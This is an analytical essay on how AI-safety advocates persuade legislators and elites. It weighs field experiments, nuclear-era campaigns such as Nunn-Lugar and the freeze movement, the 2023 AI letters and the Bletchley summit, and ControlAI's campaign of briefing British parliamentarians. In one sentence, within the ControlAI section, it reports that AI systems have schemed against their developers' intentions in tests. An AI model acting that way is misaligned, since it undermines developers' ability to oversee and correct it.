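All these groups started with similar estimates, so being near the top of the scale doesn't explain why the more knowledgeable people's estimates stayed the same. This is what we would expect if they had already heard the arguments and taken them into account. The fall among experts comes from only two people and could easily be chance. Newcomers may also be easier to move in any direction. No sceptic gave a lecture, but a confident lecture by one might have lowered newcomers' estimates by just as much.

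There was no control group, such as people who heard a talk on another subject and answered the same questions twice. Random changes would go in both directions, though, and 29 increases against 6 decreases is too lopsided to be random, so something about the evening raised the estimates. It could have been the arguments, or a wish to be agreeable after an hour with a likeable speaker. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to skip the second, the results overstate the effect. Nobody checked whether the change lasted until the following week.

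The audience was also very different from a legislature. Its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book about human extinction, and their median estimate was around 50% before Soares spoke. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% on a similar question that didn't assume companies would be unimpeded. We can't tell from the Harvard results how the same one-hour event would affect a legislator who starts at 5% and attends because their party told them to.

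Kestin and Soares also asked the audience whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Before the event 93% agreed, and afterwards 96% did. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 US voters, 70% had agreed, but in a 2024 Harvard Undergraduate Association survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% did.

The difference between 40% and 93% at the same university shows how strongly the event had selected its audience. The difference between the undergraduates and the voters is more interesting for elite outreach, because Harvard produces many senators, judges and editors. If it's real, future members of the elite were harder to convince than the average voter, which fits the finding that machine learning experts worry less than the public. But the two polls took place at different times and under different conditions, and undergraduates differ from voters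 in age as well as prospects. Agreeing with a pollster also takes no effort, so the 70% figure doesn't mean that most voters had thought about extinction, and some of the students may have thought about it and disagreed.

### From reminder letters to superintelligence

The mayors in Brazil already wanted more tax revenue, and they could send letters without asking anyone's permission. Legislators who hear about superintelligence may not share the advocate's aim, and they can't halt AI development alone. The measures that advocates consider sufficient would also cost a great deal. The Brazilian result is most relevant to modest requests that an official can grant personally, such as asking an agency to test a new model or adding a question to a committee hearing. It gives little reason to expect that a 45-minute session would win support for an international treaty.

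The evidence also differs. The instructor in Brasília could cite trials in which only some taxpayers received letters. Nobody can run a trial on human extinction, so an advocate has to rely on theoretical arguments, expert opinion and tests of present AI systems. Only the tests resemble what the mayors saw, so an advocate who wants to use the Brazilian approach should probably lead with them and explain what they don't prove. The explanation matters because officials were poor at distinguishing large studies from small ones.

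In other ways AI might be an easier subject. Few officials have a settled opinion on it, many admit that they feel uninformed, and the newcomers at Harvard changed their views the most. The briefings that failed in the state legislatures were also rather dull. A one-page summary of matching grants for college buildings gives a legislator no personal reason to act, but coming to believe that their children may die would give them a very strong one. The null result for those briefings therefore doesn't rule out a large effect from briefings on AI risk.

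But the legislator has to believe it, and experts disagree. Anyone who briefs a legislator on extinction can expect a company, a party colleague or a sceptical professor to give the opposite briefing soon afterwards. Nobody at the convention in Brasília argued against reminder letters, and apart from Kestin's questions at Harvard, these experiments mostly measured how officials respond to hearing one side. The effects may be smaller once officials hear a reply, especially from people who know more about the technology than they do.

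High stakes could make legislators weigh evidence more carefully, or make them more politically cautious. On a minor bill, a legislator may follow whoever seems trustworthy because checking isn't worth the time. On a bill that could reshape a major industry, the same legislator might read the evidence properly, and then the quality of the argument would matter more and the speaker's identity less. Or party leaders and donors might start paying attention, and their wishes would matter more than the argument. We can't tell which would happen from the experiments on veterans' bills and college funding, because neither subject was important enough to cause these reactions.

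The practical advice that carries over best is about who delivers the message. If legislators trust neutral staff more than advocates, an AI safety group may do better to brief committee staff and parliamentary researchers, and let them brief the politicians. The group would lose control of its message, since a good staffer would include the objections, but hearing those objections might also make legislators more likely to believe the message.

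Evidence on constituent opinion is more encouraging. Butler and Nickerson found an effect on real votes, and legislators can accept a reliable poll without trusting a lobbyist's judgement. I would still hesitate to say that constituent opinion has more effect than expert information in general, because the experiments took place in different legislatures, on different subjects and with different measures of success. No one has randomly given some legislators a technical briefing on AI risk and others a poll of their own districts on the same bill. Advocates need that comparison to choose between elite and mass outreach.

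Advocates could easily learn a good deal from their own campaigns. Suppose a group briefs 100 legislators about a bill as popular as the average veterans' bill in the Southern state, and its briefings are as effective as the staffer's. About 20 of the 100 will cosponsor the bill, but 16 would have done so anyway. If the group claims credit for all 20, it overstates its influence fivefold. Most groups can't brief every legislator at once, so they could choose at random whom to brief first, then compare those legislators with the ones still waiting.

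## What earlier campaigns achieved: nuclear arms and the AI letters of 2015 to 2023

Campaigns about nuclear weapons are the nearest precedent for campaigns about extinction from AI. Since 1939 scientists, foundations and protesters have tried to change American nuclear policy through private meetings and street protests. The stakes were much higher than in the experiments with reminder letters and veterans' bills. But nobody kept a comparison group, so it is much easier to find out what followed each campaign than what it caused.

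### How Congress came to pay for securing Soviet weapons

The Nunn-Lugar programme is probably the best case for elite outreach. Congress created it in late 1991 to help the collapsing Soviet Union secure and dismantle its weapons. It is named after Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Richard Lugar, a Republican senator.

Nunn had worried about nuclear accidents for years before anyone lobbied him. At a White House forum in 1995, he recalled visiting American nuclear bases in Germany in 1975, where a guard slipped him a note asking him to come to the barracks. He went, and heard that some of the soldiers guarding the weapons were on drugs. He later asked the US Strategic Air Command how well each superpower could tell where a single missile had come from. He was told that the Americans were fair at it and the Soviets much worse, and he was alarmed that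 the Soviets might blame the United States for somebody else's attack. A few days after the failed coup of August 1991, he met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who was evasive about who had controlled the weapons during his captivity.

Nunn and Les Aspin, his counterpart in the House of Representatives, tried to add money for weapons security and humanitarian aid to the annual defence bill. They had to withdraw the proposal because members disliked giving aid to the Soviet Union, the White House offered little support, and neither chamber had included the measure in its version of the bill.

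*Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis 2013) describes how foundations had already spent years supporting people who studied the problem. The Carnegie Corporation of New York had funded work on avoiding nuclear war since 1983, and the MacArthur Foundation gave the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, $5 million in 1989. Both foundations also paid for meetings where legislators and scholars got to know one another. Carnegie funded *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, in which Ashton Carter and his colleagues at Harvard studied how control over the Soviet arsenal could break down.

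On 19 November 1991 Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought Carter and two other experts to meet Nunn and Lugar. The senators' aides were working on a similar plan, and three of the aides stayed with Carter to draft a bill. Two days later Carter repeated his briefing over breakfast to 16 senators from both parties. Nunn and Lugar published an article in The Washington Post the next day. The Senate then passed their amendment by 86 votes to 8, the House agreed, and President Bush signed it on 12 December.

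Accounts of the dates differ. Carter and William Perry, one of the other experts at the meeting, wrote that the Senate voted on 28 November. A National Defense University case study gives 25 November, which is more likely because the 28th was Thanksgiving. Nunn remembered withdrawing the earlier proposal in late September, but the case study implies mid-November. The withdrawal date matters because a reversal within a fortnight would be stronger evidence of the briefing's effect than one that took two months, when much else was changing.

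The Senate had approved $500 million. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the programme could draw on $400 million in its first year, all of it transferred from other Pentagon accounts. Nunn said the money moved slowly because officials had to cut other spending to fund the programme and the Bush administration had little enthusiasm for an idea that came from Congress. He added that the new governments in the former Soviet republics struggled to make decisions. But by December 2009 the programme had eliminated or deactivated 7,514 nuclear warheads and 768 intercontinental missiles. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had given up all their nuclear weapons. Perry and Carter both joined the Clinton administration and helped to run the programme they had recommended.

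Carter's briefing clearly helped. Nunn said the report had "an astounding effect", and several senators who had opposed the earlier proposal changed their votes. That proposal had contained many of the same provisions and failed without the briefing. But Lugar had since joined and the Soviet Union had come closer to collapse, so the earlier proposal is a poor scientific control, although some accounts treat it as one.

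Soviet officials had also asked for help. In October Viktor Mikhailov, a deputy minister, told a group of senators that his country lacked the facilities and money to store and dismantle its weapons. The admission was humiliating for a superpower's official, which made it easier to believe. Lugar later suggested that warnings from Russian leaders had brought about the law.

Some of the senators at the breakfast may not have changed their minds about the danger. Carter and Perry described the senators' support as "not all of it motivated strictly by the problem at hand", and wrote that Nunn swore Carter to secrecy about the bargaining.

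Soskis concludes that Nunn might have passed a similar bill without the Harvard study, but almost certainly more slowly. That seems fair, and speed mattered because the Soviet Union dissolved that December. The experts gave a powerful and already worried senator a detailed plan and helped him persuade his colleagues. An AI safety group that wants to repeat their success would first need to find someone like Nunn.

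### The nuclear freeze and the argument about Reagan

The nuclear freeze movement took the opposite route. In 1979 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Wittner writes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that she planned to win over peace groups, then other large organisations, then middle America, before taking the issue into elections. Enthusiasts in western Massachusetts put the freeze on the ballot in November 1980 without waiting for this, and it won in 59 of 62 towns.

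On 12 June 1982, between 750,000 and a million people rallied for the freeze in New York. That autumn voters approved it in nine of the ten states that held referendums, and support averaged 72% in polls the following year. The movement won this support while talking openly about mass death, the kind of message that came last in the tests for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. But Americans in 1982 had seen photographs of Hiroshima and had heard members of their government discuss fighting a nuclear war. Cortright (2022), in a review of *Freeze! The Grassroots Movement to Halt the Arms Race*, cites a 1981 poll in which 70% thought nuclear war was a real possibility. Campaigners against superintelligence have no comparable photographs, so they can't assume that equally blunt messages would work.

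The movement failed in formal terms. The House passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983, but amendments had muddled it. Cortright, a sympathetic historian who led a disarmament group in the 1980s, accepts that the resolution did nothing to restrain the nuclear build-up. The Senate rejected a similar resolution. The Democrats backed a freeze in 1984 and lost the presidential election heavily to Ronald Reagan, who never negotiated one.

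Historians still argue about whether the movement changed Reagan's policy, but it worried his staff. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* quotes White House memos from 1982 in which one aide warned that the freeze could crowd out every issue except jobs, and another recommended adopting the movement's language to co-opt its supporters. Reagan claimed that "foreign agents" had helped to start the campaign, although the FBI and CIA had found no evidence that the Soviets directed it.

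Reagan's language about nuclear war changed too. In April 1982 he began to say that such a war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. In 1987 he and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a class of missiles. Wittner gives the movement much of the credit, partly because Gorbachev often met its leaders and took their advice. If Wittner is right, the best-known example of mass outreach also depended on access to Gorbachev.

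Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, thinks Wittner gives the movement too much credit. In his account, Reagan saw it as a domestic political obstacle. The White House tried to split the movement by raising abortion and school prayer, which divided its religious supporters from its secular organisers. Peterson also attributes some of the freeze's popularity to the recession, when unemployment reached 10.8% and voters resented rising military budgets. Reagan had favoured abolishing atomic weapons as early as 1945, so he didn't get the idea from the protesters.

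A newer book, Freeman's *Dreams for a Decade*, credits both activists and governments with moving the superpowers from limiting weapons to reducing them. Griffith (2025), reviewing the book, objects that the Reagan administration rejected what the freeze movement wanted. The administration's "zero option" would eliminate intermediate-range missiles on both sides, whereas a freeze would have kept the existing ones. The administration also stationed hundreds of new missiles in Western Europe over the protesters' objections, then gave them up in exchange for the Soviet Union giving up its own.

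However, Wittner, in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, says the administration took the zero option from protesters' banners to undercut their movement. Both historians could be right, since European protesters may have supplied the proposal, and the missiles they opposed may have given Moscow a reason to accept it.

The movement probably changed what Reagan said and when he wanted to be seen negotiating, but the evidence that it changed the treaty is much weaker. The memos Maar quotes are mostly about winning the public argument. By 1987, the movement had lost most of its force and the Soviet Union had a new leader.

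Activists can claim more credit for some smaller decisions in Congress. Cortright describes a five-year lobbying campaign that helped cut the planned number of MX missiles from 200 to 50, and a later one that led Congress to stop funding nuclear tests. In both cases the activists asked for something specific that legislators could do through the budget.

Nunn and Lugar's success doesn't show that elite outreach works better than mass campaigning, because they asked for much less than the freeze movement did. They wanted a tiny share of the defence budget to reduce a rival's arsenal with the rival's consent, and no large American industry stood to lose. They got a law in weeks. The freeze movement had millions of supporters but never got its treaty, which would have required a popular president to abandon one of his main policies. An international halt to superintelligence is a large demand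 like the freeze, whether its advocates approach elites or the public.

### The letter that reached Roosevelt

People who worry about AI have long been interested in Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a 72-page study in which Katja Grace examined whether Szilard had foreseen nuclear weapons and reduced the danger. His most famous attempt to reduce it was the Einstein-Szilard letter of August 1939, which alerted President Franklin Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb.

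The FDR Library's *Found in the Archives* (2011) explains that Albert Einstein was to sign the letter because he was famous and already knew the Roosevelts. Alexander Sachs, an economist who had long advised the president, delivered it in person that October. Roosevelt told an aide, "This requires action." By November, a new advisory committee had recommended that the government buy uranium oxide and fund more experiments, according to the Library of Congress (2020).

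As elite outreach, the letter was a clear success, because a trusted messenger reached the right person and got an answer. The Nuclear Museum calls it "vital". But the committee's first grant was only $6,000, and the official history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, describes Roosevelt's approval as the first of many decisions that led to the Manhattan Project. British scientists later supplied much better evidence that a bomb was practical, and the project began only in 1942, after America had entered the war. The United States might well have built a bomb without the letter, but even a few months' delay could have mattered, since Japan surrendered only weeks after the first successful test.

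Szilard mainly feared a German bomb, and his warning was sincere and reasonable given what he knew. It still helped to start a weapons programme against Germany, which never came close to building a bomb. The parallel with the founding of OpenAI is imperfect because Szilard wanted the American government to speed up its research.

By the spring of 1945 Szilard doubted that America needed the bomb. A Space.com article, *How Albert Einstein Helped Blackmail President Roosevelt Over Manhattan Project Funding*, describes how he and Einstein asked for another meeting with Roosevelt, who died before it could happen. President Truman sent Szilard to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who was keen to use the bomb. Szilard's credentials were if anything better than in 1939, but he no longer had a sympathetic president, and he was now asking the government to hold back.

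### *Superintelligence* and Puerto Rico

AI risk reached opinion leaders mostly through a book and a conference. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter that August, adding that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and Bill Gates and Sam Altman praised it the following year. Their endorsements helped others take the subject seriously without looking eccentric. Some of this concern predated the book. In May 2014, Stephen Hawking and three other scientists warned about superintelligent machines in a newspaper article tied to the release of a Johnny Depp film.

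In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, then less than a year old, held a private conference in Puerto Rico. Bostrom and others who worried about superintelligence met leading AI researchers there, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Musk also attended. The institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and thousands of people signed it. Musk then pledged $10 million, and by July the institute had awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects.

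This is the clearest chain of events in the early history of AI outreach. Musk was already worried, but the conference gave him a research agenda to pay for and a group of respectable scientists who wanted the work done. It is much harder to tell whether the researchers changed their minds, because the letter didn't mention extinction and someone who expected superintelligence to take centuries could have signed it. It also contained no demands on governments, so the lack of new laws afterwards isn't a failure.

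### The letters of 2023 and the Bletchley summit

The Future of Life Institute asked for much more in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It wanted every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to step in if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed this "pause letter", including Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. No leading laboratory announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 at the time, but he didn't present this as a response to the letter. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, two weeks before the letter appeared.

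Even so, in April twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act responded with a public letter. They found parts of the pause letter alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention, and they called for a world summit. Because they named the pause letter, this is unusually direct evidence that it influenced politicians' stated support. It isn't evidence that the pause letter produced the Act, which the European Commission had proposed two years earlier.

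The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, followed on 30 May. Its signatories included Altman, Hassabis and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google. The statement reached front pages around the world, and Verma (2023) covered it for The Washington Post that day in *AI poses 'Risk of Extinction', say experts*. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak told the British public that his government was looking at the matter very carefully, and a week later he announced a summit on AI safety.

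It is tempting to conclude that the statement caused the summit, but the British government had already begun to move:

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter |
| 29 March | The British government proposes to regulate AI without new laws for the time being |
| 24 April | It promises £100 million for a taskforce on the most advanced models |
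| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and his office says they discussed "existential threats" |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement |
| 7 June | Sunak announces the summit |
| 1–2 November | The summit takes place at Bletchley Park |

The statement can't have caused the taskforce or the meeting with the companies. It may have affected how Sunak presented the summit, or made him more confident that other governments would come. The pause letter came early enough to have influenced all these decisions, but so did ChatGPT and GPT-4. Sunak also wanted Britain to lead in a growing industry, and a summit would have served that aim even if he thought extinction unlikely.

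At Bletchley, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they accepted no binding limits. Britain turned its taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute to test new models, and the Biden administration announced an American one. The governments also backed an international scientific report, chaired by Bengio, and agreed to meet again.

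These real changes in policy came within a year of the first letter. Advocates and company executives clearly helped put the subject on the agenda, but nobody can say how much. Biden's deputy chief of staff told the Associated Press that the president had become more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David.

### From safety to security and growth

The mood lasted a little over a year. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. Labour won the British election that July after promising binding rules for the companies with the most powerful models. Donald Trump won the American election in November and revoked Biden's order on AI in January 2025. That same month, the British government published a plan to use AI for economic growth.

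France called its summit in February 2025 the AI Action Summit. Vice-President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. Days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and emphasised crime, cyberattacks and weapons. In June the Trump administration also dropped "safety" from the name of the American institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Labour had not introduced its promised AI bill by the end of 2025.

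The change in language makes the losses look larger than they were. Organisations with staff, money and a continuing task survived better than the phrase "AI safety" did. The British minister responsible said that the institute's work would not change, and the institute went on testing models for dangerous capabilities. Bengio's first full report appeared in January 2025.

It isn't clear that the original elites lost interest. Biden and Sunak left office, and their successors had other priorities. Governments were also under pressure to find economic growth, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to show China catching up. Chatbots had become ordinary products without causing a catastrophe, as people who worried about raising the alarm too early had predicted. All of these explanations fit what happened, and each would require a different response from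 advocates. Briefing new ministers could help if the problem was turnover, but it wouldn't remove a fear of falling behind China.

Fifteen months passed between the Bletchley and Paris summits. Nunn-Lugar lasted more than twenty years, under presidents of both parties. Congress had written the programme into law and kept funding it, and Lugar defended it in the Senate until 2013. Carter and his colleagues needed most senators' attention for only about two weeks. Advocates who want governments to restrain AI companies for years can't rely on one moment of alarm unless they use it to create something that outlasts the alarm.

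### What so few cases can show

These cases are too few to give a success rate for either route, and people remember them because something important happened. Carnegie sponsored many meetings in the eight years before the famous one. A foundation that does this has a fair chance of having the right experts available when a crisis comes, which may be a good use of money. But most of the individual meetings probably changed no laws, so advocates who cite only the successful one will expect too much from their own.

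Accounts of these campaigns often come from people who took part in them. Former activists wrote much of the history of the freeze, and Carter and Nunn both had reason to be proud of their law. Even honest participants may remember their own part best. Ord (2022), a philosopher who studied the development of the atomic bomb for lessons about AI, recommends treating that history as another traveller's account of a nearby country rather than a map. Events could have gone differently even from the same starting point.

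Documents can sometimes narrow the uncertainty. Soskis could not establish how much of the Harvard study's advice ended up in the Nunn-Lugar law, but someone could compare the two texts. Doing the same for Bletchley would require the government's internal drafts from before and after the extinction statement, and British official papers from 2023 aren't due at the National Archives until the 2040s.

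## The British campaign to brief legislators one by one

In late 2024 ControlAI began asking British legislators to sign a statement that mentions the risk of human extinction from AI. By May 2026, 125 had signed, and that September one signatory introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Most of the figures come from ControlAI or its allies, and there was no comparison group, but parliamentary records and the press confirm much of what the supporters later did.

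### From a cold email to a bill

The campaign has five steps. ControlAI approaches a legislator, briefs them, asks them to sign the statement, encourages them to speak in public, and then helps them with debates, amendments and bills.

Leticia García Martínez, who leads this work, writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, but this was slow. She then started writing to people she had no connection with, and more of them agreed to meet than she had expected. If they didn't answer, she kept writing, because getting a reply often depends on the email being at the top of a crowded inbox at the right moment. At the end of a meeting, she tries to ask which colleagues might also be interested.

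Legislators had a practical reason to accept a briefing. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. Around 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI and mostly used chatbots for simple tasks, such as help with a speech. In a 45-minute briefing, they could ask what they called "silly questions".

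Two people from ControlAI usually attend. They start by showing the legislator the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction and its signatories, because García Martínez thinks a campaigner lacks the authority to claim convincingly that AI could kill everyone. They then explain why the signatories are worried. Engineers train an AI system on data rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so they can't fully explain what it does, and in some tests AI systems have schemed against their developers' intentions. The briefers add that bridges, medicines and aircraft must meet safety standards before the public uses them. They also bring newspaper articles and a YouGov poll, commissioned by ControlAI, in which 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove that AI systems are safe before releasing them.

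The list of names is persuasive partly because it leaves out everyone who didn't sign. A legislator who sees Geoffrey Hinton's name doesn't learn from it that the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% in 2023. That figure would still be alarming for most technologies, so ControlAI could include it without ruining its case.

Some legislators suspect that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investment. García Martínez answers that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. Other legislators doubt that AI could become so powerful. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones". One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any project that posed an unacceptable risk.

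Another legislator interrupted García Martínez to ask what to do about it. "I can go home very aware and still not know what to ..." the legislator said, as she recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She now mentions possible next steps earlier in the meeting.

### Why ControlAI asks for a signature

The statement first says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. It then says that specialised AI benefits science and medicine, but warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It ends with a call for the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI.

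ControlAI wants signatures partly because praise for a briefing is weak evidence of support, since parliamentarians are polite and seldom tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time. García Martínez looks instead for actions, such as signing, introducing a colleague or offering to sponsor an event. This at least distinguishes stated support from access, which many groups fail to do.

The other reason is ControlAI's theory of common knowledge. In the strict sense, something is common knowledge when people know it, know that others know it, and know that others know that they do. A private briefing can't create common knowledge. An MP may leave convinced but still keep quiet, for fear that colleagues would find the subject ridiculous. Speaking up is less risky if the MP can see that forty colleagues from several parties have already signed.

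Suppose ten legislators would sign after a good briefing regardless of what others did, thirty more would sign once they saw ten names, and another sixty would sign only once they saw forty. The first ten signatures would be the hardest to get, the next thirty would take steady work, and the last sixty would each take ControlAI much less effort. The theory therefore predicts that support will grow slowly until it passes a threshold, then faster as legislators increasingly recruit one another.

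García Martínez sometimes uses "common knowledge" more loosely, to mean that many people have heard of the problem. Private meetings could achieve that, but only a public list of supporters or a public debate would show each legislator where the others stand.

The staffers and MPs who first saw ControlAI's text predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez was discouraged and at times believed them. They were clearly wrong, and campaigners who avoid the word with officials should take that into account. But the signatories endorsed a sentence that reports what other people have said, and it is true whether or not the signatories agree. ControlAI's success therefore shows that legislators will sign a text that mentions extinction, but it is weaker evidence of how many of them expect it.

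A Labour MP could also sign mainly to remind the government of a promise in Labour's manifesto. A sceptic would probably be least comfortable with the statement's sentence about national security, because there the signatory makes the claim directly.

### How fast support grew

Sources date the start of the campaign to September, November or December 2024. García Martínez counts her meetings from September, when ControlAI began briefing parliamentarians and asking for signatures, but dates "systematic" briefings from November. ControlAI's page about its British work also gives November. A study on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author covers the campaign from December, when they say ControlAI began its cold approaches.

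García Martínez held over 150 meetings between September 2024 and February 2026, and 140 of them were first briefings. She met the parliamentarian in person in 126 of those briefings and only staff in the other 14. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

By 5 May 2026, according to lgonza's study, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings and had 125 signatories. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. The supporters included Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI. ControlAI had between 9 and 15 full-time employees over the period, but only about three worked on briefing British politicians, and together they held two or three meetings a week.

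García Martínez describes three phases of growth. The first few supporters were very hard to get. Growth from about 10 supporters to between 40 and 50 was steady and depended on the number of briefings. After that, supporters began to introduce colleagues, meetings became easier to arrange, and interest spread from one parliamentarian to another. This pattern is roughly what the theory predicts, and it fits the field experiments in which legislators' positions seemed to influence their colleagues.

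The published totals partly support her account. By mid-May 2025, about a third of the 70 or so parliamentarians she had met had signed, which is around 25 people, or four a month since November. The total passed 100 around December 2025, so ControlAI must have gained about 11 a month in between. Growth then slowed to about five a month, and the total reached 125 by early May 2026. At the end of July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the total as "more than 125".

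Growth therefore sped up in 2025 but seems to have slowed again in 2026. In a later post covering the period to February, García Martínez wrote that the message was "spreading faster and faster". That may have been true of speeches and press coverage, and ControlAI had also begun to ask supporters for something stronger than the statement. But the most willing legislators may have signed by then, and the theory of common knowledge doesn't predict how many people will still refuse once everyone can see the list.

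The acceleration in 2025 has other possible causes. ControlAI's staff had become better at explaining the problem. García Martínez also mentions that AI was improving quickly and that sexualised deepfakes had made some parliamentarians doubt whether existing law was adequate. Each of these would have helped even if no legislator had looked at the list of names.

About 48.5% of the legislators who had not already supported the campaign signed after a meeting, up from one in three in May 2025. That is an impressive rate for such a strange subject. Most of those who signed had few or no follow-up meetings, whereas CeSIA's head thought that a single half-hour with a minister's chief of staff achieves almost nothing. But backbenchers have more freedom than a chief of staff, and signing requires less of them than changing policy.

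The 48.5% rate leaves out people who signed without a meeting. If ControlAI had met 160 uncommitted legislators, that rate would mean about 78 signed after a meeting, which by my rough arithmetic leaves about 47 of the 125 who signed without one. The study attributes only 5 to 10 signatures to the more than 10,000 emails that British subscribers sent to their representatives, so perhaps 40 people signed after an email from ControlAI, a conversation with a colleague or some other contact. This would be good evidence for the theory if colleagues recruited most of them, but weaker evidence if many simply answered an email, since signing might then have been easy.

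### Eight other British campaigns

To judge whether 125 signatures is a lot, lgonza and the co-author compared the campaign with eight others. They concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient in recent British political history, and that giving ControlAI more money to brief lawmakers would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. Both disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found, and that ControlAI commented on a draft. They invite criticism.

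Two of the comparison campaigns didn't recruit national legislators. Greenpeace collected 223,737 pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in about two months. I calculated the following yearly rates for the rest from the study's totals.

| Campaign | What counted as support | Total | Time | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signing its statement | 125 | 16 months | 94 |
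| Zero Hour | Backing its climate and nature bill | 246 | About 5.5 years | 45 |
| People's Pledge | Backing a referendum on the EU | 87 | About 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask | Signing a parliamentary motion on climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Joining a caucus | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 9 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signing open letters | About 50 | About 3 years | 17 |
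| Results UK | Joining parliamentary groups on its issues | 375 | 40 years | 9 |

The paper treats Zero Hour as the closest match because it is also a small organisation that asks politicians to back a specific position. Both campaigns have recruited about 35 MPs a year. Zero Hour's total includes 192 MPs, and ControlAI's includes about 46, recruited in 16 months. ControlAI seems to have recruited twice as fast overall only because of its supporters in the Lords and the devolved legislatures. Members of the Lords can speak with authority and amend bills, but they don't face voters, so signing probably carries less risk for them.

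The People's Pledge and the Big Ask counted only MPs, and both recruited them much faster than ControlAI did. If ControlAI's campaign is counted from September 2024, its overall rate falls from 94 a year to 75, below that of the People's Pledge.

This table also disadvantages long campaigns, because most organisations recruit their easiest supporters first. It would be fairer to compare ControlAI's first 16 months with Zero Hour's first 16 months than with Zero Hour's average over more than five years. Results UK has spent four decades building relationships with politicians and never tried to collect names quickly.

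The paper also compares the share of potential recruits that each campaign signed up. It gives 8.9% of all parliamentarians for ControlAI and 6.8% of councillors for the Palestine campaign. But 8.9% implies a total of about 1,400 parliamentarians, which is roughly the membership of Westminster alone, and a quarter of ControlAI's signatories sit outside Westminster. Counting only the 93 signatories at Westminster gives 6.6%.

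The comparison is also harder because the two campaigns asked for different kinds of support. The authors rate ControlAI's request as a "high" commitment, the same as backing Zero Hour's bill. Someone who backs a bill accepts specific duties and costs, whereas ControlAI's signatories asked for binding rules without saying what they should be. But politicians had discussed climate change for decades, while anyone who signed ControlAI's statement in early 2025 risked looking eccentric. I would call ControlAI's request moderate in substance but unusually awkward socially.

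The study rates the issue's novelty as "very high", which is fair for superintelligence but less so for extinction risk. Rishi Sunak had already hosted a summit on the dangers of advanced AI, and Labour had promised binding rules. ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it started, but some people there had already heard of the subject.

The comparison uses eight campaigns chosen for variety, all of them well known and fairly successful. That makes it harder on ControlAI in one respect, since ControlAI would have looked better next to failed campaigns. But these campaigns succeeded at different things, and few were trying to collect legislators' signatures as fast as possible. A stricter test would take every British campaign of the past twenty years that asked legislators to sign something and compare the number of signatures each had after the same number of months.

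The people who accepted a meeting were probably also more open to the subject than those who ignored several emails. If so, the 48.5% rate would fall as ControlAI worked through the rest of Parliament, and each additional briefing a donor paid for would probably achieve less than the early ones did. Signatures per legislator approached would be a more useful figure than signatures per legislator met.

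Despite these problems, the study makes a good case that three people with no contacts can quickly build a group of supporters from several parties. It doesn't establish that this reduces the risk of extinction cheaply, which also depends on whether signatures lead to laws and whether those laws would work. The Big Ask's climate bill was in the government's programme within 18 months of the campaign's launch and became law two years later. But that campaign also had 200,000 people writing to their MPs, over 100 allied organisations and a public that already accepted the problem.

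### Ministers hear mostly from industry

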